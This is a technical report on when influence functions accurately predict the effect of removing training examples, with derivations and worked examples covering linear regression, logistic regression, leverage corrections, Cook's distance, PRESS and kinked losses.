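# Where influence functions can be trusted, from linear and logistic regression to the frozen final layers of deep networks

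## What an influence function estimates and what it assumes

An influence function is a formula that estimates how a trained model would differ if some of its training examples had been missing. This is useful when a model makes a mistake, or when a few rows of a dataset look doubtful, and someone wants to know what the model would have done without those rows. Deleting the rows and retraining would reliably answer the question, but doing that for every example in turn takes as many training runs as there are examples, which is rarely practical. The influence function gives an estimate with much less computation.

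For example, in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) trained a logistic regression, a model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, to predict which of about 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Twenty-four of the patients were children under ten, and three of those had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the 21 children who had not, leaving four children, three of whom had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. Its coefficients did little to reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the indicator for being a child. But for a misclassified child picked at random, the influence estimates of the four training children were 30 to 40 times as large as those of the next most influential patients.

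The idea is much older than that. Jaeckel (1972), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a Bell Laboratories memo, started from the jackknife, a method that recomputes an estimate with each observation left out in turn to measure its variability. Leaving an observation out gives it a weight of zero. Jaeckel instead gave it slightly less weight than the others and took the limit as the difference shrank. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, used what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator to study its robustness. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, measured the effect of deleting each observation from a regression without rerunning the regression. In the economic data he used, which covered 1947 to 1962, deleting 1951 moved the fit furthest, although the model fitted 1956 worst relative to the expected error,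 so the most influential observation need not be the one the model fits worst. Machine learning made little use of these methods until Koh and Liang's paper.

### From deletion to a derivative

Training, in what follows, means choosing the parameters θ, a list of d numbers, that make this total as small as possible:

L(θ) = ℓ₁(θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, which is larger when the model does worse on it. The last term is L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters with strength λ. The parameters at the minimum are θ̂. The gradient gᵢ is the slope of ℓᵢ at θ̂, with one number per parameter. The Hessian H is the d × d matrix of second derivatives of the total at θ̂, including the penalty, and describes how sharply the total curves in each direction. A convex function never curves downwards, and a strongly convex one curves upwards by at least a fixed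 amount in every direction, so it has exactly one minimum. If the losses are convex, any λ above zero makes the total strongly convex, because the penalty adds λ to the curvature everywhere.

Now give example i a weight w, so that w = 1 is ordinary training and w = 0 is deletion, and write θ(w) for the minimiser at each weight. Half an example isn't something anyone can collect, but fractional weights turn deletion into the end of a continuous path, and a path has a derivative. At a minimum the slope of the total is zero, so at every weight

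∇L(θ(w)) − (1 − w)∇ℓᵢ(θ(w)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to w, at w = 1, gives H(dθ/dw) + gᵢ = 0, and therefore

dθ/dw = −H⁻¹gᵢ

Jaeckel's memo already contains this formula for a single parameter. Deletion changes w by −1. If θ kept moving at its initial rate all the way down to weight zero, it would shift by

θ(0) − θ(1) ≈ H⁻¹gᵢ

That is the influence estimate for the parameters. The actual effect is the shift in the parameters after retraining, also called the leave-one-out effect when a single example is deleted. For several examples, the estimate sums their gradients before multiplying by H⁻¹, giving H⁻¹Σgᵢ. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2026) analyses this form.

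A small example shows the formula and its error. Take the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, with loss ½(θ − yᵢ)² on each and no penalty. The minimiser is the mean, 4. Each number contributes a curvature of 1, so H = 5, and the gradient for the last number is 4 − 10 = −6. The influence estimate for deleting it is therefore −6/5 = −1.2. The mean of the other four is 2.5, a change of −1.5, so the estimate has the right sign but is a fifth too small. If the 10 is given weight ½ instead of being deleted, the minimiser is 3.33, close to the linear estimate of 3.4. The minimiser doesn't change linearly with the weight because removing the 10 also reduces the curvature, from H = 5 to H = 4.

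Both factors in H⁻¹gᵢ affect the estimate. The gradient measures how strongly the example pulled on the parameters. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of the "resistance" of the other examples. In directions where those examples add little curvature to the total loss, a small pull moves the parameters a long way. They tested this on a logistic regression that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training image that shared the test image's label came out as helpful and every other image as harmful. With the full formula, many images with the same label came out as harmful.

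### From parameters to predictions

Usually the parameters themselves are not what anyone wants to know about. Let f(θ) be the quantity of interest. By the chain rule, its predicted change after removal is

∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹gᵢ

If f is the score that a linear model gives a test input x, then f(θ) = θᵀx and ∇f is x. If f is the loss on a test example, a positive influence value means that removing training example i would raise that loss, so the example was helping. In the hospital case, the one training child who had not returned had a strongly positive value, and the three who had returned had strongly negative ones.

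The formula also takes little computation to reuse. One computes H⁻¹∇f(θ̂) once for each test quantity, then multiplies it by each training example's gradient. Building and inverting H takes on the order of nd² + d³ operations. Koh and Liang avoid this with an iterative solver that only multiplies H by vectors, which takes on the order of nd operations per step.

The chain rule introduces a second approximation. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) separates the two. The first replaces the path of the parameters with a straight line, and the second replaces f with a linear approximation. The second adds no error for a linear model's score, which is already linear in θ. For a loss or a probability it does add error, so the predicted change in f can be wrong even where the parameter shift is right.

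Papers differ on sign and scale, so mixing their formulas can easily give the wrong sign or an answer n times too large. Koh and Liang average the losses instead of summing them and define influence as the effect of *adding* weight, which gives −H⁻¹gᵢ, with H the averaged Hessian. Removing a point changes its weight by −1/n, so the two minus signs cancel. Because the summed Hessian is n times the averaged one, the predicted shift is the same as the H⁻¹gᵢ above, where H is the summed Hessian. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) includes the 1/n explicitly in the formula. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses the removal sign, leaves out the 1/n and scales everything to unit length, so its scores are similarities between −1 and 1 and no longer predict an amount of change.

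A penalty of strength λ on an averaged loss corresponds to one of strength nλ on a summed loss. In the summed form, which *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) also uses, the penalty keeps its full strength when an example is removed. From here on, "influence estimate" means the predicted change after removal, with summed losses.

### What has to hold

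The derivation makes four assumptions. The first is that the loss has a single minimum with upward curvature in every direction. H has no inverse without that curvature, and if there were several minima, "the model retrained without example i" would be ambiguous because training could end at different ones. How much curvature the theory needs, and where, is less settled. Older guarantees required strong convexity at every θ, which even convex problems often lack. The logistic loss, for example, flattens out for very confident predictions. Rubinstein and Hopkins give a guarantee for the Newton step, a close relative of the influence estimate that uses the curvature of the retained data. For a convex loss, their guarantee requires strong convexity and smoothness only in the neighbourhood of that step.

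The parameters must also be at the minimum, because the derivation set the slope of the total to zero. If training stopped early and left a slope r, the same first-order calculation, started from the stopped parameters, predicts a shift of H⁻¹gᵢ − H⁻¹r. The second term estimates the shift that the rest of training would have produced, and it is the same whichever example is removed. Koh and Liang make the same point in an appendix. So early stopping need not affect a comparison between examples, but it can distort the estimate of how far retraining to the minimum would move the model from its current parameters.

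Third, the loss must have two derivatives. Koh and Liang tested a case where it doesn't, a support vector machine. This is a linear classifier whose loss is zero for any example classified correctly by a large enough margin and rises in a straight line for the rest. The second derivative is zero on either side of the kink where the two pieces meet, so H doesn't reflect how close an example is to the kink. The influence estimates were considerably too large. Koh and Liang then kept the trained weights but used a smoothed version of the loss for the influence calculation. Over the 100 most influential examples, the new estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in the original loss. The success of such a simple fix suggests that a kink in the loss is among the less worrying violations.

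The last assumption is that the removal is small enough for a linear approximation to be accurate, and it causes most of the trouble in convex models. The example's weight always goes from 1 to 0, so its share of the total curvature has to be small. In the toy case, the 10 supplied a fifth of the curvature and the estimate fell short by a fifth. With a thousand numbers, the shortfall would be a tenth of one percent. Losses other than squared error add a second source of error, because the curvature of the *remaining* examples changes as θ moves. A large n helps with both problems but doesn't guarantee accuracy. If only a handful of examples carry information about a direction in parameter space, the estimate behaves in that direction as it would on a small dataset, however many rows the full one has.

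Sindlinger and colleagues note that deep networks usually violate the first two assumptions, because their loss surfaces are often flat or curve downwards in places and training rarely runs to convergence.

### Three ways for an estimate to be right

An influence estimate can be accurate in three ways, and which of them matters depends on how it is used. It can rank the training examples correctly, from most helpful to most harmful. It can have the right sign, so that examples marked as harmful really are. It can also have the right size, so that a predicted change of 0.3 in the test loss is a change of 0.3 after retraining. An analyst who wants a list of rows to inspect by hand needs only the ranking. In one of Koh and Liang's experiments, on spam filtering with a tenth of the labels flipped, checking emails in order of influence repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest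 training loss. Deciding whether a deletion would improve the model requires the right sign, and predicting whether it would flip a borderline decision requires the right size.

The usual test is to retrain without some examples and plot predicted against actual effects. Spearman correlation compares the two rankings and ignores everything else. It equals 1 when the order is perfect. Pearson correlation equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, whatever its steepness, and a few extreme examples can dominate it. The slope of that line, with actual effects on the horizontal axis, is the one that has to do with size: at 1 the estimates are on the right scale, and below 1 they are too small. Neither correlation can stand in for it:

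predicted = ½ × actual, for every example ⇒ Spearman = 1, Pearson = 1, slope = ½

High correlations also don't guarantee that the estimates have the right sign. If the actual effects are −3, −1, 2 and 4 and the estimates are −1, 1, 4 and 6, both correlations are perfect and the slope is 1, yet the second estimate has the wrong sign. Stopping training early can leave a nonzero gradient, which produces this kind of constant offset, so the intercept of the fitted line is worth checking too.

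Much of the literature reports correlations, which can be high even when the estimates are wrong in size. *MathaMAGICal* (2026), which traces how a model acquires abilities during training, checks its predictions against retraining by Spearman correlation. When Koh and colleagues removed whole groups of examples from logistic regressions, they found Spearman correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but the errors in size were often large. The choice of examples also matters. Koh and Liang plotted the examples with the largest *predicted* influence, which is a sensible way to use a limited number of retrainings, but such a plot would miss an example with a small estimate and a large actual effect.

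## Estimating a removal in linear regression, where the exact answer is known

Checking an influence estimate normally requires retraining. But in linear regression with squared loss, the actual effect of removing one example equals the influence estimate divided by a number computed from the same fit. We can therefore calculate the estimate's error exactly for every example without retraining.

The model predicts xᵢᵀθ for an input xᵢ with d features, and the loss on example i is ½(xᵢᵀθ − yᵢ)². The residual rᵢ = xᵢᵀθ̂ − yᵢ is the prediction minus the label at the trained parameters, though statistics texts usually give it the opposite sign. The gradient is gᵢ = rᵢxᵢ. Each example adds xᵢxᵢᵀ to the curvature, so H is the sum of those products plus λI, where λ is zero for ordinary least squares and positive for ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty.

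### Where the missing factor comes from

The influence estimate leaves the removed example's curvature in H. The squared loss has the same curvature at every θ, so the new minimum lies exactly one Newton step away, as Rubinstein and Hopkins point out for quadratic losses in general:

actual shift = (H − xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹gᵢ

This seems to require a new matrix inverse for every example, but the Sherman–Morrison formula avoids that. Subtracting the product of a vector with itself changes a matrix in only one direction, so the new inverse is the old one plus a correction built from that vector:

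(H − xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹ = H⁻¹ + H⁻¹xᵢxᵢᵀH⁻¹ / (1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ = xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ

Now multiply both sides by xᵢ. The first term on the right becomes H⁻¹xᵢ and the second becomes H⁻¹xᵢ times hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), which add up to H⁻¹xᵢ/(1 − hᵢ). Since gᵢ is just a multiple of xᵢ,

actual shift = H⁻¹gᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

hᵢ is the leverage of example i. It lies between 0 and 1 and is the share of the curvature in the example's direction that comes from the example itself. Cook used this approach in 1977 for ordinary least squares. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) gives a short proof for ridge regression and notes that the result is exact for any set of inputs. The result doesn't require a large n, normally distributed noise, or a linear true relationship.

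So the influence estimate has the right direction but is too small by exactly the fraction hᵢ. The same goes for the predicted change in the model's output at any test input, because that output is linear in θ.

### A worked example

A regression through the origin has one parameter, the slope. Suppose we fit one with no penalty to the four points (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 8). The first three lie on a line of slope 1, and the last is well above it. The sum of x² is 30 and the sum of xy is 46, so the fitted slope is 46/30 ≈ 1.533.

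The model predicts 4 × 1.533 = 6.133 for the last point, which is 1.867 below the label. The gradient is therefore 4 × (−1.867) = −7.467, and dividing by H = 30 gives an influence estimate of −0.249 for the change in slope when the point is removed. Refitting to the remaining three points gives a slope of exactly 1, so the estimate is less than half the actual change of −0.533. Dividing the estimate by one minus the last point's leverage, 16/30, gives the actual change, −0.249 / (1 − 16/30) = −0.533.

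| Removed point | Leverage | Influence estimate | Estimate ÷ (1 − leverage) | Slope after refitting | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/30 | 0.0178 | 0.0184 | 1.552 | 0.0184 |
| (2, 2) | 4/30 | 0.071 | 0.082 | 1.615 | 0.082 |
| (3, 3) | 9/30 | 0.160 | 0.229 | 1.762 | 0.229 |
| (4, 8) | 16/30 | −0.249 | −0.533 | 1.000 | −0.533 |

For the first point, the estimate is only about 3% too small.

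*The Memory Perturbation Equation* (2023) derives the shift from removing any amount ε of a point's weight. In this report's notation, the shift is εH⁻¹gᵢ / (1 − εhᵢ). Removing half the weight of the last point lowers the slope by 0.170, and removing the other half lowers it by a further 0.364.

Leverage doesn't depend on the label. If the last point had y = 800 instead of 8, removing it would have an enormous effect, but the estimate would still be too small by the same 53%. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that a single outlier can shift a least-squares fit arbitrarily far. That is a problem for the regression, but the relative error of the influence estimate grows only if the point's input is unusual.

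Because the shortfall differs between examples, it can also change their order. Suppose two examples have estimates of 0.30 and 0.25 and leverages of 0.1 and 0.5. Their actual effects are 0.33 and 0.50, so the example with the smaller estimate has the larger effect. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small regression in which the point with the highest leverage has the largest actual effect on a test prediction, but another point has the largest estimate. Hu and colleagues also prove that such failures exist whenever two particular points differ in leverage, but they choose the label noise and the test input to produce the failure, so the proof shows that the ranking can fail at the top, not that it often does. They call the missing leverage "previously overlooked", which is fair of the machine learning literature but not of statistics, as they acknowledge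 by citing Cook for the formula.

### How large the shortfall usually is

Without regularisation, the leverages xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ sum to d. This total is the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix H⁻¹Σxᵢxᵢᵀ. When λ = 0, Σxᵢxᵢᵀ is H, so this matrix is the identity, which has d ones on its diagonal. The four-point example has one parameter, and its leverages sum to 1/30 + 4/30 + 9/30 + 16/30 = 1.

The average leverage, and therefore the average shortfall, is d/n. This is a negligible 0.1% with 10 features and 10,000 examples, but 50% with 500 features and 1,000 examples.

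Ridge regularisation lowers the sum of the leverages. *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) splits the data into perpendicular directions. A direction in which the examples supply curvature c contributes c/(c + λ) to the sum instead of 1, so the penalty barely affects directions in which the data vary a lot and almost eliminates the contribution of those in which they hardly vary. In the four-point example, a penalty of λ = 10 lowers the sum from 1 to 30/40. The leverage of the last point falls from 0.53 to 0.40, and its influence estimate becomes −0.340, while the actual change is −0.567. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) finds a similar dependence on n, d and λ in logistic regression, where the leverage also depends on the predicted probability.

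Individual leverages can be far from the average, though. In the four-point example, the average is 0.25, but the leverages range from 0.03 to 0.53. A common rule of thumb is to check any point with more than twice the average leverage, which here is only the last point. In a large table, high leverage usually comes from rare features. If a column is nonzero in only one row, that row has a leverage of 1 in an unregularised fit, however many other rows there are.

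The formula fails when an example's leverage is exactly 1. The fit then passes through the example, so the residual is zero and the formula gives 0/0. Cook warned about this case. Without that example, the remaining data don't determine every coefficient, so there is no single retrained model to compare with. Any λ above zero prevents this by keeping every leverage below 1.

When there are more features than examples, every leverage typically approaches 1 as the penalty approaches zero. The residuals and influence estimates then approach zero, but the actual effects generally don't. Hastie shows that the residual and 1 − hᵢ share a factor of λ, which cancels when one is divided by the other. This leaves a finite answer even at λ = 0, where the model uses the smallest-norm parameters that fit the data perfectly. *Benign overfitting beyond prediction* (2023) derives a separate leave-one-out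 formula for that model, since the usual one no longer applies directly.

### An exact shift does not give an exact test loss

For a test loss, the chain rule adds an error of its own, and with squared loss that error has a simple form. Let e be the prediction minus the label on a test example, and let δ be the change in that prediction after the removal. The squared loss changes from ½e² to ½(e + δ)², so

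change in loss = eδ + ½δ²

The usual influence calculation gives only eδ. The theorem in *Rescaled Influence Functions* also uses the gradient of the quantity of interest, so it doesn't cover the ½δ² term either.

The omission matters most when the model already predicts the test example well. For a test point at x = 2 with label 3, the four-point fit predicts 3.067. Removing the last training point lowers the prediction to 2, so the loss rises by 0.498. The first-order term, with the exact shift, is −0.071. It has the wrong sign because it accounts for the prediction moving down from slightly above the label, but not for it overshooting the label.

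If the test label is 2 instead, the removal makes the prediction perfect and the loss falls by 0.569. The first-order term with the exact shift is −1.138, which is twice the actual change and would make the loss negative. The plain influence estimate of −0.531 is much closer, but only because its two errors happen to cancel. Dividing by 1 − hᵢ can therefore make a loss estimate worse if the second-order term is still missing. In linear regression, it is easy to avoid this by computing the new prediction exactly and then putting it into the loss.

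### Cook's distance and PRESS

Statisticians have long used this formula for two standard diagnostics, usually without mentioning influence functions.

Cook's distance measures how far deleting an example moves the whole fit. It takes the exact parameter shift, weights it by the curvature of the data and divides by d times the estimated noise variance. For ordinary least squares this simplifies to

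Dᵢ = (tᵢ²/d) × hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ)

where tᵢ is the studentised residual, the residual divided by its own standard error. A large value can therefore come from a badly fitted label, an unusual input or a moderate amount of both. Cook gives the example of a point with t = 1 and a leverage of 0.9, which has the same distance as one with t = 5.2 and a leverage of 0.25. In his economic data, the highest leverage belonged to 1962, not to 1951, the most influential year.

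Cook judged the distance by comparing it with confidence regions for the parameters. Removing 1951 moved the estimate to the edge of the 35% region, and he suggested that in an uncomplicated analysis each removal should keep the estimate within about the 10% region. In the four-point example, removing the last point gives a distance of 3.43, at the edge of roughly the 84% region. Using the influence estimate instead of the exact shift would give a distance of 0.75, at the edge of roughly the 55% region.

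The distance has no sign and refers to no particular test input, so it can't show whether an example helps or harms a given prediction. It does bound how far any prediction can move. Relative to its own standard error, no prediction moves more than the one at the deleted example's input, so if that one barely moves, there is no need to check the others.

PRESS, the predicted residual error sum of squares, measures how well the model predicts examples it has not seen. It is the sum of squared errors when each example is predicted by a model trained without it. The formula gives each left-out error as rᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), so a single fit is enough. The last of the four points has an error of −1.867 in the full fit and −1.867 / (14/30) = −4 when left out. Over all four points, the sum of squared errors is 7.5 in the full fit, and PRESS is 23.0.

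Hastie gives an argument for this result, due to Golub, Heath and Wahba, that needs no matrix inverse. Deleting the point (4, 8) gives a slope of 1, which predicts 4 at x = 4. If the point is then put back with the label 4, it lies exactly on the line, so the fit doesn't change. Lowering the label from 8 to 4 in the full dataset must therefore lower the fitted value at x = 4 from 6.133 to 4. This drop of 2.133 equals 4 × 16/30, because a fitted value changes by hᵢ for each unit of change in its own label.

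### Using the exact formula

For a single removal in linear regression, there is little reason to use the plain influence estimate. Computing the leverages takes one factorisation of H and then one solve per example, which is about as much work as building H. *Long-Memory Reservoir Computing for Data-Scarce Dengue Forecasting* (2026) uses this shortcut for a model whose several outputs share the same leverages. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a textbook, includes R code that fits the Boston housing data once and then computes the coefficients without each observation, at one line per deletion. The saving is less clear when d is so large that H has to stay implicit, because each leverage then needs its own iterative solve. When several examples are removed at once, correcting for each one separately ignores how they interact.

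Software often centres the data and fits the intercept separately. Leverages computed from the centred features then omit the intercept's contribution, which can make the answer inexact. *A New Formula for Faster Computation of the K-Fold Cross-Validation* (2022) gives the correct divisor for that case, 1 − hᵢ − 1/n. It also advises against computing the leverages by explicitly inverting the matrix, which can introduce error too.

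The ridge formula also holds λ fixed, so if retraining would include choosing λ again, the formula gives only the effect at the old value. Many people choose λ by minimising PRESS, and *Influence of single observations on the choice of the penalty parameter* (2019) examines how a single observation can affect that choice. For the few examples where this might matter, deleting the row and repeating the search is simple, because one decomposition of the remaining data gives PRESS at every λ.

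## Estimating a removal in logistic regression

Logistic regression has no exact deletion formula like the one for linear regression. The curvature of its loss depends on the parameters, so removing one example shifts the parameters and changes the curvature that the remaining examples contribute. When examples greatly outnumber features, the influence estimate is usually close, and a one-step correction that takes little compute removes part of the remaining error. The main exceptions are datasets in which one label is rare.

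The model computes a score xᵢᵀθ, called the log-odds, and converts it into a probability pᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−xᵢᵀθ)) that the label yᵢ is 1 rather than 0. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Differentiating it once and then twice gives

gᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

H = Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ + λI

The gradient has the same form as in linear regression, with pᵢ − yᵢ as the residual. The Hessian H differs because each example's term is weighted by pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is 0.25 when pᵢ is 0.5 and 0.0099 when pᵢ is 0.01 or 0.99. An example with a confident prediction therefore adds very little curvature to H, even if the prediction is wrong and the gradient is large, as can happen when the example is mislabelled.

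### The Newton step

The influence estimate H⁻¹gᵢ has two sources of error. H still includes the removed example's curvature, and the retained examples' weights in H change as retraining moves θ.

The Newton step corrects for the removed curvature but not for the changing weights. Newton's method finds a minimum by repeatedly jumping to the lowest point of a quadratic approximation. Here it starts at θ̂, uses only the retained data and stops after one jump. The slope of the full objective at θ̂ is zero, so the slope of the retained part is −gᵢ, and the jump is

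Newton step = (H − pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹gᵢ

The subtracted matrix is still a multiple of xᵢxᵢᵀ, so the Sherman–Morrison derivation for linear regression carries over. With the leverage now defined as hᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ, it gives

Newton step = H⁻¹gᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

*Approximate Cross-Validation with Low-Rank Data in High Dimensions* (2020) derives the same result with an L2 penalty. The idea goes back to *Logistic Regression Diagnostics* (Pregibon, 1981), which noted that suitable software can compute such diagnostics with almost no extra work once the model has been fitted. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) builds on Pregibon's formula to develop an attribution method for neural networks. It applies the formula to the log-odds of a test example, a linear score for which the chain rule adds no error. Its scores have the opposite sign to those in this report because it subtracts the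 retrained output from the original one.

With more than two classes, an example contributes curvature in several directions, so the correction requires solving a small linear system with about as many unknowns as there are classes, rather than dividing by a single number.

Low leverage is less reassuring in logistic regression than in linear regression. The SAS manual *The LOGISTIC Procedure* warns that leverage can become very small when the predicted probability is below about 0.1 or above about 0.9, even for an unusual input. *Influence Measures for GLM Logit*, from the documentation of the Python library statsmodels, reruns an example from Pregibon's paper with 39 cases and three parameters. Cases 4 and 18 have the largest Cook's distances, 0.43 and 0.33, but their leverages are only 0.087 and 0.095, close to the average of 3/39 ≈ 0.077. They are influential because the model fits them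 badly. Case 31 has a higher leverage, 0.246, but a Cook's distance of only 0.055.

For case 4, the Newton step is less than 10% longer than the influence estimate. It may still understate the change from removing the case because, according to statsmodels, one-step estimates are usually accurate for small changes but understate large ones.

### An example with only an intercept

The simplest logistic regression has only an intercept, so its single parameter is the log-odds of a positive label. Without a penalty, the fitted probability is the share of positives, so the retrained model is easy to compute by hand.

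Suppose 2 of 10 examples are positive. The log-odds are log(2/8) = −1.386, and removing one positive lowers them to log(1/8) = −2.079, a change of −0.693. The gradient of a positive example is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 and H is 10 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so the influence estimate is −0.8/1.6 = −0.500. Each example has a leverage of 0.16/1.6 = 0.1, so the Newton step is −0.500/(1 − 0.1) = −0.556.

| Data | Removed example | Leverage | Influence estimate | Newton step | Actual change |
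|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positives in 10 | positive | 0.1 | −0.500 | −0.556 | −0.693 |
| 2 positives in 10 | negative | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.139 | 0.134 |
| 200 positives in 1,000 | positive | 0.001 | −0.005000 | −0.005005 | −0.005013 |
| 2 positives in 1,000 | positive | 0.001 | −0.500 | −0.501 | −0.693 |

In the first row, the Newton step closes less than a third of the gap. Removing a positive lowers the fitted probability from 0.2 to 0.111, which reduces the weight of each retained example from 0.16 to 0.099. This lowers the curvature, so the parameter moves further than the Newton step predicts. A second Newton step, starting where the first ended, brings the total change to −0.686.

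Removing a negative example has the opposite effect. The probability rises to 0.222, the weights grow slightly and the Newton step overshoots by 4%. So a Newton step can overshoot or undershoot, whereas in linear regression the influence estimate of a parameter shift is always too small.

The error in the influence estimate depends only on the number of positives. If we remove one of *a* positives, the actual change is log(1 − 1/*a*) and the influence estimate is −1/*a*, whatever the total number of examples. With 200 positives in 1,000 examples, the estimate is within 0.3% of the actual change. With 2 positives, as in the last row, it misses 28% of the change, whether there are 10 examples or 1,000. The Newton step hardly helps in the last row, because the removed example contributed only a thousandth of the curvature.

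In fraud detection or the diagnosis of rare diseases, a dataset with a million rows can behave like a small one. If there is only one positive, the influence estimate for the change in log-odds from removing it is −1, but the retrained log-odds go to minus infinity because every remaining label is negative. A penalty would keep them finite if it also applied to the intercept, but it often doesn't.

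### How many examples are enough

The derivative of the weight pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) with respect to the log-odds is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(1 − 2pᵢ), which is never larger in size than the weight itself. So if an example's log-odds change by t, its weight grows or shrinks by a factor of at most eᵗ. Losses whose curvature changes at a rate limited in this way are called pseudo-self-concordant.

This limits the error of the Newton step. Let t be the largest change in log-odds, up or down, that retraining causes for any retained example. If we measure the length of a shift using the curvature of the retained data, the relative error is at most (eᵗ − 1)/t − 1, or roughly t/2 when t is small. For a change of 0.1, the limit is about 5%. In the first row of the table, the change is 0.693, so the limit is 44%, and the actual error is 20%.

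Fisher, Liu and colleagues, in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics*, use pseudo-self-concordance to derive a sample size. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their theorem requires

n ≥ R²d⋆/μ⋆

R limits how fast the curvature can change, and for logistic regression it can be set to the length of the longest input. The effective dimension d⋆ equals the number of parameters if the model correctly describes the data. μ⋆ is the curvature of the average loss over the population in its flattest direction. In the intercept-only model, R and d⋆ are both 1 and μ⋆ is p(1 − p), so the condition requires np(1 − p) to be large. When positives are rare, np(1 − p) is approximately the number of positives, which fits the pattern in the table. The constants also depend on the data, so the theorem shows how the required n grows but not its value for a particular dataset.

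The theorem bounds the distance between an example's influence computed from a sample and its influence in an infinite population, and the squared distance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. This helps someone judge whether an influence value would stay about the same on fresh data. The theorem does not bound the difference between the estimate and the result of retraining on the data at hand, which is what a retraining test measures.

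Rubinstein and Hopkins give rates for logistic regression with Gaussian features, assuming that d is much smaller than √n and that the true parameters are of moderate size. Up to logarithmic factors, a Newton step for one random removal has an error of about d/n², and the gap between the Newton step and the influence estimate is about d^1.5/n². The shift itself is about √d/n, so the Newton step's relative error is about √d/n and the relative gap is about d/n. The two methods are about equally accurate when there are few features, and both improve quickly as n grows. The Newton step has an advantage when there are many features. These rates don't cover very rare labels, which would require an extreme intercept.

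Earlier guarantees were much weaker. They relied on the penalty for curvature everywhere, and their bounds scaled with the inverse cube of its strength. Rubinstein and Hopkins calculate that at the penalty strength that typically gives the best test loss, such a bound would grow in proportion to n, although in practice the estimates improve with more data.

### Comparisons with retraining

Koh and Liang ran the best-known test in their 2017 paper. They trained a logistic regression to recognise handwritten digits, using 55,000 images from MNIST. The model had 7,840 parameters, one for each of the 784 pixels in each of the ten classes. They chose a test image that the model got wrong, found the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on its loss, and retrained without each of them in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

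Koh and Liang first computed the estimates with an exact solution of the linear system, then repeated the comparison with a stochastic solver that uses one training image per step. They averaged ten runs of 5,000 steps each, fewer steps in total than there were training images, and the estimates remained accurate. A single run gave noisier estimates but still identified the most influential images.

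This setting was favourable because the L2 penalty was strong enough to keep leverages low. The penalty of 0.01 on the averaged loss corresponds to λ = 550 on a summed loss. For the weights of a single class, it adds as much curvature in each direction as 2,200 examples that have a predicted probability of 0.5 for that class and inputs of length 1 pointing in that direction. The result therefore supports influence estimates for well-regularised models but is weaker evidence about models with weak penalties.

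In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) trained logistic regressions on two small medical datasets, Cancer and Diabetes, and deleted 20 randomly chosen examples one at a time. They split the difference between the estimates and the results of retraining into five parts, all of which were small. Random deletion avoids the bias of testing only examples that the method singled out, but most random examples have little effect, so 20 of them may not include a difficult one. The two tests complement each other, but neither includes a very rare label.

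### Losses and penalties with kinks

The Newton step also needs second derivatives, so a kink in the loss or penalty causes trouble for it too. The support vector machine in Koh and Liang's test used the hinge loss max(0, 1 − s), where s is the margin, the model's score multiplied by a label of 1 or −1. Ignoring the kink at s = 1 leaves only the penalty's curvature in H. The estimate then ignores how the other examples limit the change in the parameters, which is why it came out much too large.

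The smooth version they substituted was

t log(1 + exp((1 − s)/t))

The second derivative of the smoothed loss is a narrow bump centred on the kink, with a height of 1/(4t) and a width proportional to t. Examples close to the kink therefore now add curvature, while distant ones still add almost none. The estimates had a correlation with the actual changes of 0.95 at t = 0.001 and 0.91 at t = 0.1, so the precise value of t doesn't seem to matter much, although the correlation got worse when t was too large.

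The lasso has a kink in its penalty rather than its loss. It penalises the sum of the absolute values of the parameters, which sets many of them to exactly zero. *Approximate Cross-validation* (2020) notes that the usual one-step method doesn't directly cover the lasso. *Approximate Leave-One-Out for Fast Parameter Tuning in High Dimensions* (2018) handles kinks in both losses and penalties by smoothing them, and *A scalable estimate of the extra-sample prediction error via approximate leave-one-out* (2018) uses the same approach to derive a formula for the lasso.

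Another common approach is to assume that the parameters at zero will stay at zero and then take a Newton step in the others. This can fail even with one parameter. Suppose we fit θ to the numbers 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 with squared loss ½(θ − yᵢ)² and a penalty of 5|θ|. The minimum is at θ = 1. Removing the 6 moves it to exactly 0, but the Newton step gives −0.25 because it doesn't account for the penalty's kink at 0. The method can also miss a parameter that moves away from zero. With the numbers −3, 2, 2 and 2 and the same penalty, θ is 0, so the method predicts no change for any removal, but removing the −3 raises θ to 1/3.

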